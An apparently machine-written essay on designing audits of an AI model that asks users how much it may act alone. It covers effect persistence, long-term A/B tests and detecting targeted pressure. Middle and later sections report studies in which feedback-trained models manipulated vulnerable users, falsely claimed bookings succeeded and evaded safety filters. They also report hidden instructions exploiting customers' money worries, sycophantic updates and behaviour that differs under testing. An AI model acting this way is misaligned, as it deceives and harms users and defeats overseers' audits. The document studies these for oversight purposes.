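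| 55% and 55% | 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 | No net effect at either time, though individual changes may cancel out |

A selection effect would also disappear once everyone gets the same question, so the developers should rule it out before they conclude that the gap was a reporting effect.

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, measures how much of an effect lasts by dividing the later gap by the earlier one:

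$$\gamma = \frac{\text{gap at follow-up}}{\text{gap during questioning}}.$$

In the second row, $\gamma$ is 10/25, or 40%. If 700 people in each group answer both times, and the errors in the two gaps are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 62%. The interval is wide for a fairly large experiment, mainly because the error in the smaller gap is large relative to the gap itself.

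The ratio also describes averages, not individuals. In Coppock's hypothetical example, half of the sample changes at first and then reverts, while the other half changes only later. Both gaps would be the same size, so $\gamma$ would be 100% even though nobody's change had lasted.

### How long such effects last

Most survey experiments measure effects within minutes. The political scientists Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk objected in 2007 that the political importance of these effects depends on how long they last, and that the relevant periods are "weeks, or months, not minutes".

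The early evidence was mixed. In one experiment Coppock describes, support for regulating hog farms was 24.1 points higher after a news story in favour of regulation than after a story against it. Three weeks later the difference was 25.2 points. In another, news about the political strategy behind the European Union's enlargement made people 0.44 points more cynical, on a five-point scale, than news about the issues did. After a week the difference was 0.02. A third experiment found an effect of 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, which fell to 0.41 after ten days. Only about half of the participants came back, and the later figure did not differ significantly from zero or from 0.71, so it would be wrong to conclude that the effect had gone.

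Coppock ran 18 experiments, most of them repeats of published ones, and asked the outcome questions again after about ten days. On average, 44% of the original effect remained, with a standard error of 2 points, but the share varied widely between experiments. Describing a gun law in terms of public safety or individual rights had a clear effect on support for it at first, but none that Coppock could detect ten days later. Research reports on whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93% of their effect.

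He had expected this pattern because a frame briefly makes people give more weight to something they already know, while new information gives them something more to consider. Effects he predicted would persist weakly kept 18% of their strength, those he predicted would persist moderately kept 34%, and those he predicted would persist strongly, mostly from information, kept 58%. Classifying the experiments took judgement, and with hindsight he would have moved a few to a different category. The broad contrast still seems credible, since he registered his predictions for ten of the experiments in advance.

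This suggests that the effect of the friendly tone in the assistant's question "Shall I just take care of things for you?" may fade within days. The effect of a claim such as "people who let me act alone save three hours a week" is more likely to last, whether or not the claim is true. But Coppock studied political opinions, mostly among paid online participants, and chose some of the experiments because their immediate effects were large. The effects of an assistant's questions could fade at a different rate.

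The interval before the follow-up also affects the conclusion. In one experiment, Coppock gave people newspaper opinion pieces and measured their views three times. After 10 days, 52.1% of the effect remained, and after 30 days, 50.0% did. If the effect had kept halving every 10 days, only about an eighth would have remained at 30 days. A single follow-up at 10 days could not have shown whether the effect had settled or was about to disappear. The developers therefore need at least two intervals, one of them about as long as the assistant will keep using the record.

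### The post-period and the cookie-cookie-day comparison

Companies that test changes to websites have a similar problem. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) point out in *Focusing on the Long-term* that an effect measured during an online experiment doesn't always predict the effect after users have adjusted to the change. They wanted to measure "ads blindness" in Google's search advertising, in which people who have seen poor ads become less inclined to click on any.

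If a random group of users sees more ads than usual for three months, its clicks will differ from everyone else's simply because the pages differ. This direct effect is often much larger than any change in the users themselves, and it varies with the season and other updates to the system. In a later account of the work, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, the researchers say they found it basically impossible to remove this variation with a statistical model.

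They instead changed the design by adding a *post-period* after the three months, in which both groups see the same ads. Since the pages no longer differ, any remaining difference in clicks must come from what the groups saw earlier. A similar period before the experiment checks that the groups behaved alike. The assistant's follow-up survey is a kind of post-period that gives every group the same question instead of the same ads.

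The researchers can learn from a post-period only after the treatment has ended. To follow the change as it happens, they use a *cookie-cookie-day* comparison. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a browser. One group of cookies gets the new treatment every day. Each day, the system also gives it to a fresh sample from a large pool of cookies that otherwise get the old treatment. Both groups therefore see the same thing on any given day, and the only difference is that the first group has been seeing it for weeks.

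Hohnhold and colleagues applied this to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. Users became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads they had been seeing, and each group approached a new stable level. The curves had roughly the form

$$L(t) = L_\infty\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t}),$$

where $L(t)$ is the change after time $t$, $L_\infty$ is the change that users eventually reach and $\lambda$ is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. If $\lambda$ were one third per month, 63% of the eventual change would have appeared after three months, so an experiment of that length would understate it considerably. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years because of these studies, with benefits for users and for the business.

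If the assistant questions people every month, its developers could run the same comparison. They would compare 2,000 users who have had policy $p$ for six months with 2,000 who have had policy $q$ until now and are getting $p$ for the first time. If the records show 76% for the first group and 71% for the second, the 5-point difference comes from the earlier questioning. It might still be a change only in what people report, because experienced users may have learned that "go ahead" is the quickest way to end the conversation and say it without meaning it. Google measured what people did, but the developers would be measuring what people told the questioner that had trained them. They would need a different questioner to find out whether anyone's view had changed.

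Researchers at Microsoft later criticised the method as costly and imprecise. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, analyse a version that splits users into many groups and moves them to the new treatment one group at a time. Each comparison then uses only two small groups. They propose using just two groups for the whole experiment and calculating

$$(T_t - T_1) - (C_t - C_1),$$

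where $T_t$ is the treated group's average in period $t$ and $C_t$ is the control group's. In a simulation of 14 days, the true speed of learning was 0.33. Their method estimated it at 0.34 with a standard error of 0.05, while the many-group version gave 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1, which is practically no information.

The two-group formula gains precision by assuming that any growth in the gap comes from a change in the users, so a treatment that happens to work better in December would look like learning. Sadeghi and colleagues think that such seasonal effects are rarely large enough to matter. An assistant that manages calendars could be an exception, because people's willingness to delegate may well depend on how busy they are. The cookie-cookie-day comparison avoids this problem because both groups get the same treatment on the same day. It needs a larger sample, but a company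 with very many users can supply one. Both methods go wrong if people delete their cookies and reappear in another group, which is less of a risk for the assistant if its users sign in.

### When the first measurement changes people

The developers may also want to ask users for their views before the assistant interviews them, to measure how much each person's views change. But this early question could itself affect Ana's later answers, by making her think about delegation for the first time or putting her on guard against a later attempt to persuade her.

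The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design in 1949 that can detect this. The *Solomon four-group design* separately randomises whether people get the early measurement and whether they get the treatment. Suppose the treatment is an interview by the assistant, and the assistant interviews the untreated users only after the follow-up. The results might be as follows.

| Early question | Interview by the assistant | "Act on its own" at follow-up |
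|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | No | 48% |
| No | Yes | 56% |
| No | No | 50% |

Among people who had no interview, the early question lowered the share from 50% to 48%, which is the effect of the measurement alone. Among people who had no early question, the interview raised the share from 50% to 56%, an effect of 6 points. Among people who had the early question, the interview raised it from 48% to 60%, so the early question doubled the interview's effect to 12 points. Developers who asked everyone the early question would report 12 points, although the interview raises the share by only 6 among ordinary users, who never get that question.

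The design also includes people who are first questioned at the follow-up. Comparing the other participants with them can reveal a change that both policies cause, which a comparison between the two policies can't show.

Comparing the two effects requires a large sample because the estimate of the 6-point difference between them includes sampling error from all four groups. The developers would need about 2,180 people in each group, or some 8,700 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With fewer people, it would be safer to leave out the early question and rely on random assignment to make the groups alike.

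*Panel conditioning* is the effect of earlier interviews on later answers in a survey that returns to the same people many times. The Current Population Survey interviews each household eight times over sixteen months. Each month's sample contains households at all eight stages, all selected in the same way, so their unemployment rates should be about equal. Krueger, Mas and Niu found that in the first half of 2014 the rate was 7.5% among people in their first interview and 6.1% among those in their eighth.

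Some of that gap may come from panel conditioning, since people learn which answers lead to more questions. But households that move or refuse to continue leave the sample, and they may have more unemployment than those that stay. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, but it shows that results can drift by more than a point across repeated interviews even when the questions stay the same.

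The assistant's developers can avoid conditioning at the follow-up by asking each person only once. If they want results after one week, one month and six months, they can randomly split the users into three groups and contact one group at each interval. With 1,000 users per policy, each group would include about 333 from each policy. The gap would then have to be about 11 points for an 80% chance of detection, compared with 6.3 points if everyone answered at the same interval.

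### A month of conversations with an AI

Shi and colleagues also ran a much longer experiment with OpenAI, published in August 2026. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked, and to use either text or one of two styles of voice. Before and after the 28 days, they asked participants in a questionnaire whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants could choose both a chatbot and a human.

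| Topic of the conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Change | Change in share choosing a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points | −10.3 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points | −1.5 points |

After adjusting for people's initial preferences and whether they used text or voice, the researchers found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. Familiarity alone can't easily explain these differences, because the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day. Only the personal group shifted away from humans significantly more than the non-personal group did.

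However, the groups already differed on day 1, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI. If the groups were about equal in size, that difference is more than three standard errors, which random assignment would rarely produce. Dropout is a possible cause. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, after excluding many who had missed daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked the idea of confiding in a machine may have been more likely to give up if they had to do it every day.

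The initial imbalance can't by itself explain the rise, because each change is measured in the same people on day 1 and day 28. A group that started high by chance would also tend to fall back afterwards. However, if people who tired of their personal conversations left and people who warmed to them stayed, the remaining participants would show a larger rise than the whole group would have. The direction of the result is believable, but 11.6 points may well be too high.

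The final questionnaire came from the researchers rather than ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that participants were simply trying to please the chatbot. Shi and colleagues wanted to find out whether the preference shift in their five-minute experiments was durable, and a month of exposure is more informative than five minutes. But they gave the final questionnaire on the last day of that month. Without another survey some weeks after the conversations stopped, we don't know whether the shift outlasted them.

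The experiment also studied conversation rather than elicitation. The groups differed in what they talked about, not in how a system questioned them, and nobody had set ChatGPT to find out what people wanted. The experiment shows that regular conversations with an AI can change how willing people are to turn to it. The developers would have to test on their own users whether a few questions about calendars and bills could do the same.

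### When a remaining gap is misleading

Dropout is a worse problem at a follow-up than during an interview, because people have had weeks to lose interest. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 users in each group reply, and 56% of those in one group and 46% in the other choose "act on its own". Depending on how the 300 missing users in each group would have answered, the gap for everyone could be anything from −23 to +37 points. Coppock deals with missing people by assuming that the treatment didn't affect who came back. That is plausible when people have read an opinion piece, but less so when the assistant has pressed users twice, because some of them may ignore any further message about it. Even if the response rates are equal, different kinds of people may be missing from each group. The developers could take a random sample of those who didn't reply and try much harder to reach them, for instance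 by telephone and with a payment. If 90 out of 100 then answer, the remaining uncertainty is much smaller.

A gap can also persist because people remember their first answer and repeat it, even to a different questioner. Coppock tested for this by changing small details of the follow-up, such as whether the options ran across the page or down it, and found that the changes made a negligible difference. This is only weak evidence against the problem, because a person who remembers an opinion can repeat it in any layout. Asking about new cases would be a better test. The company could describe an unexpected bill and a double-booked meeting, and ask what the assistant should do about each. It could also let people set how the assistant will handle their tasks from the next day, so that their choice has consequences.

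Finally, a change can last because the questioning was useful. Someone who has never considered what would happen to their bills during a hospital stay may, after a good question, decide to let the assistant pay them and still agree a year later. Relentless pressure could produce the same numbers. To separate the two explanations, the developers could add a third group that gets the same facts and considerations on a single page, with time to think and no repeated requests. If 55% of this group choose "act on its own" at the follow-up, compared with 56% under policy $p$ and 46% under policy $q$, the considerations alone are enough to explain the change. If only 47% do, the pressure probably caused most of it.

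## Auditing a questioner that learns and treats people differently

An assistant that learns from its conversations may learn which users give in when pressed, and then press only them. Suppose these users make up 2% of the total, and 20% of them would say "act on its own" under a neutral policy but 80% do under the learned one. If everyone else's answers stay the same, the overall share giving that answer rises by 2% of 60 percentage points, or 1.2 points. By the sample-size formula for split ballots, the developers would need about 27,000 people per policy for an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

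The affected group could easily be smaller. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. If a policy shifted one user in 300 by 60 points, the net effect would be 0.2 points, and the developers would need 980,000 people per policy to detect it. The policy would still change 60,000 records in a service with 30 million users.

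### Evidence that training can produce targeting

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs or theft. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in. The users' background descriptions hinted at which kind they were, for example by mentioning that someone depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, were no different from the original model's.

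A learner can target people only if it can tell them apart. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when it can't. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to please simulated users. Between 0 and 50% of these users, depending on the training run, privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Each trained model then replied to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers judge who was at fault in a dispute. The readers had blamed half of the posters. The original model told about 34% of the blamed posters that they weren't in the wrong, and this figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training. The increase was almost the same for posters who asked for an honest answer as for those who made no request.

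When the model could see each user's goal during training, it learned instead to treat users differently according to that goal. It sided with at least 96% of the posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, but it sided with at-fault posters who had other goals less often than the original model did. These opposite changes would partly cancel in an average over all users, so a reference arm could miss them, though it could detect the general shift that occurred when goals were hidden. Ana's assistant can see her calendar, bills and earlier answers, so it may be able to guess a lot about how she responds to pressure.

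Real users' ratings could reward this sort of behavior. Sharma and colleagues flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and found that users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. But both training experiments used simulated users, and neither trained a model to ask about preferences. No one yet knows how often assistants learn to target real people.

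### Finding the users who are affected

If the developers knew which 2% of users were affected, they would need only about 11 of them under each policy to detect a 60-point effect, and could find them among about 550 users per policy. Even a rough guess helps. If they pick a group that makes up 10% of users and contains everyone affected, the average effect within the group is 12 points, and they need about 2,700 users per policy.

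Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested four such guesses on 15 language models playing customer-service assistants. They gave each assistant a hidden instruction to promote the option that it would otherwise have advised against. An airline's assistant, for example, had to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. The customer's message disclosed a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or, in a matched version, its opposite. The researchers counted how often the reply used the customer's situation to push the promoted option, and calculated

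$$\text{targeting} = (V_1 - V_0) - (C_1 - C_0).$$

Here $V$ is the rate for customers who disclosed the difficulty and $C$ is the rate for the matched controls, with the hidden instruction (1) or without it (0). Subtracting the controls' increase removes any rise unrelated to the difficulty.

Across the nine open-source models, targeting was 10.4 points for customers with money worries, 6.7 for those in distress, −3.4 for those who said they didn't understand the subject, and about zero for those with nobody to talk to. An auditor who had named only the last two groups in advance would have concluded that the models didn't target vulnerable people. Jiang and colleagues studied instructions from a company rather than behavior learned in training, but the same calculation would work for an assistant that had learned to target people by itself. They measured what the assistants wrote, not what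 customers then did.

Testing more groups makes the developers less likely to miss one that the policy affects, but it also produces more false alarms. If the policy affects nobody, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of giving at least one significant result. The developers can keep the overall chance below 5% by testing each group at the 0.25% level, but each group then needs about 90% more people for the same power.

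A learned policy may also treat users differently in ways nobody would think to name. If it sorts users into segments, the developers can randomly assign users within each segment to the learned policy or a neutral one. If it has no explicit segments, they can calculate how likely it is to press each user after a "check first", group users by that probability, and randomise within the groups. If the policy is targeting users, the gap between results under the two policies would be larger among those it is most likely to press.

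The developers can also directly test the effect of matching questions to people. As calculated earlier, an assistant that gave each person the more effective of forms A and B could record "act on its own" for 60%, even if it used the two forms equally often overall. If the developers instead assigned the forms at random with equal odds, the figure would be 50%, the average of the two forms' results. Both policies use each form equally often, so the 10-point difference comes entirely from who gets which form. Testing about 390 people per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

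In a longer conversation, one user's questions may make no sense to another. The developers can instead show the assistant an invented profile that doesn't match the user. They need the mismatched profile because, if they only compared a matching profile with no profile, they could mistake a general effect of personal information for targeting. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models fixed messages that called for some disagreement, with various kinds of background information. Putting the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Including an earlier conversation also raised it, even when that conversation came from a different persona.

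Shuffling can't detect a shift that affects everyone, like the one Zhang and colleagues found with hidden goals. The developers still need the fixed protocol to detect that kind of shift.

Auditors who don't know which users to look at can search the data for affected groups, but they shouldn't test a group on the same data that suggested it. Suppose they divide users into 20 groups, with 100 people per policy in each group. Even if the policy affects nobody, the largest apparent shift towards "act on its own" in any group will average about 13 percentage points.

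Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Schultz Lecture*, avoid this by splitting the participants at random. The developers would train a model on one half to predict how much the choice of policy affects each user's answer, based on what they knew about the user beforehand. They would then apply the model to the other half, sort those users by predicted effect, and compare the two policies' actual results among, say, the top fifth. The test is valid even if the predictions are inaccurate. If they are worthless, the top fifth will show the same effect as everyone else, apart from chance.

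Testing on half the data makes the smallest detectable effect about 41% larger. The first half may also contain too few affected users to learn from. With 10,000 people per policy and 2% of them affected, it would contain only about 100 affected users per policy. Chernozhukov and colleagues advise that researchers who name a few groups in advance don't need to split the sample. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (Imai, 2022) recovers some of the lost data through *cross-fitting*, in which each part of the sample takes a turn as the test set. It also adjusts the confidence intervals for random variation in how the sample is split.

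### A policy that changes during the test

If the assistant keeps training during the experiment, the groups can affect each other. Suppose policy $p$ presses reluctant users and records 71% for "act on its own", while policy $q$ asks once and records 46%. If $q$ trains on everyone's conversations, in which follow-ups often end in "go ahead", it may start using follow-ups too. If $q$ then records 60%, the measured gap shrinks from 25 points to 11, even though $p$ influences answers as much as before.

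Brennan (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, calls this *symbiosis bias* and reports that it affected a large test on a real recommender system. One remedy is to train each policy only on its own group's data, but each policy then has less data to learn from. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a service with 100,000 users has 2,000 of them, while a test group of 1,000 has only 20. A policy trained on so few may never learn to target them, so it could pass the audit and still become harmful at full scale. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes training on the pooled data, but weighting each data point according to the estimated probability that it came from either group.

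It is simpler to freeze both versions, including their instructions, as in any comparison of whole policies. In the open-source models Jiang and colleagues tested, the share of replies that pushed the company's option rose from 13.9% to 54.1% with one added sentence. The assistant can still remember what each user tells it, as long as the rule that turns those answers into questions stays the same.

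An auditor who tests a frozen version of a model can't assume that the next version will behave similarly or better. In the same experiments, GPT-4.1-mini targeted customers with money worries, but its successor, GPT-5.4-mini, was less likely to use money worries to push the company's option than to use the controls' financial comfort, giving it a targeting score of −6.7 points. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the option. But the newest Gemini model had the highest score of any model, 21.6 points.

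Updates can also come faster than long audits can finish. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to its GPT-4o model in just under a year. At that rate, a version would be replaced before a six-month follow-up ended. The developers could run a short test on every version before release, keep the reference arm running throughout, and save the long follow-ups for large changes in how the assistant asks questions. Even when nothing is wrong, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the developers should confirm any alarm on new users.

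### When the audit becomes a target

An audit becomes less informative once developers use it to select or train the assistant. Suppose they have 20 candidate versions, each of which raises the share of users choosing "act on its own" by 5 points compared with the fixed protocol. They test each version on 1,000 users, with a separate comparison group of 1,000, and release the one with the smallest gap. On average, its measured gap will be only about 0.8 points, but that is due to luck, and a new test would probably show a gap of about 5 points.

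Training can cause an audit to fail in a way that a new test won't reveal. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Because simulated users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

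The assistant could respond in the same way if its developers penalised it for a gap in the overall share of "act on its own" answers. It might ask the general question neutrally and steer the answers about payments instead. Penalising manipulative phrases might not work either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how often models used manipulative tactics and how much they changed people's beliefs and behaviour. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, how often a model used the tactics did not reliably predict how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

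Sometimes developers train on the measure they later test with. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using several reward signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, it compared versions on a small number of users, partly by the same kind of rating. The results looked good, although the model's behavior felt slightly off to some expert testers. The released model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. Still, good ratings were weak evidence that the update was safe, because the training had rewarded the model for getting them.

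The auditor should therefore keep the audit's results out of the training data and withhold some of its outcome measures from the developers. The protocol has to stay fixed between audits, but the auditor can add new questions about particular tasks each time. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, so audits should resemble ordinary use.

### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor who sees only conversations can find some suspicious behavior but can't reliably tell what caused it. Jiang and colleagues trained software to judge, from a customer's message and the assistant's reply, whether a push exploited the customer's situation. It was right 83% of the time. The software had much more trouble telling whether a company's hidden instruction had caused the push when that instruction also told the assistant to seem neutral. Given one push that came from such an instruction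 and one that didn't, it picked the right one only 53% of the time for the commercial models, and guessing would get 50%. Training it on examples of concealed instructions raised this to 84%, but an auditor won't always have the right kind of examples.

For this reason, the auditor needs control over which users get which policy. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that some biases cannot be detected just by observing people's choices. For example, a user who overlooks one success in five will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if every option succeeded a fifth less often. The assistant's logs are similarly ambiguous, because users who agree after being pressed may mostly be people who were about to agree anyway. Assigning users to policies at random removes that ambiguity. The auditor should make the assignment or at least be able to verify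 it, since a developer could otherwise send the most vulnerable users to the neutral policy.

The developers should also give the auditor the logged probability of each question. The auditor can use these probabilities to reanalyse old interviews and to group users by how the assistant treats them.

Version records should show which model, instructions and stored profile produced each conversation, and when each changed. They should also identify the training data, so the auditor can check that it did not include the reference answers. Williams and colleagues point out that only the company that trains a model can test it on the kinds of conversation it was trained on, where learned targeting is most likely to appear. An outside auditor needs either those conversations, with personal details removed, or a way to run tests on them inside the company.

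Finally, the auditor needs the respondents' consent. The players whose choices make up *Rushes* (2026), a dataset of human preferences, belonged to an Xbox program for people who volunteer to test unreleased material. They saw a page explaining that researchers would log their anonymised interactions and might publish them. Volunteers like these may differ from ordinary users, and the people most easily swayed may be missing from the sample or too common in it. The auditor should ask for consent before assigning anyone to a policy, so that the assignment can't affect who takes part. The auditor can explain that the study compares ways of asking about preferences without revealing which answers the assistant is suspected of encouraging. Afterwards, the auditor should tell participants which policy they had and let them change their recorded preference, because the experiment may have left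 some of them with an assistant that pays bills without asking.
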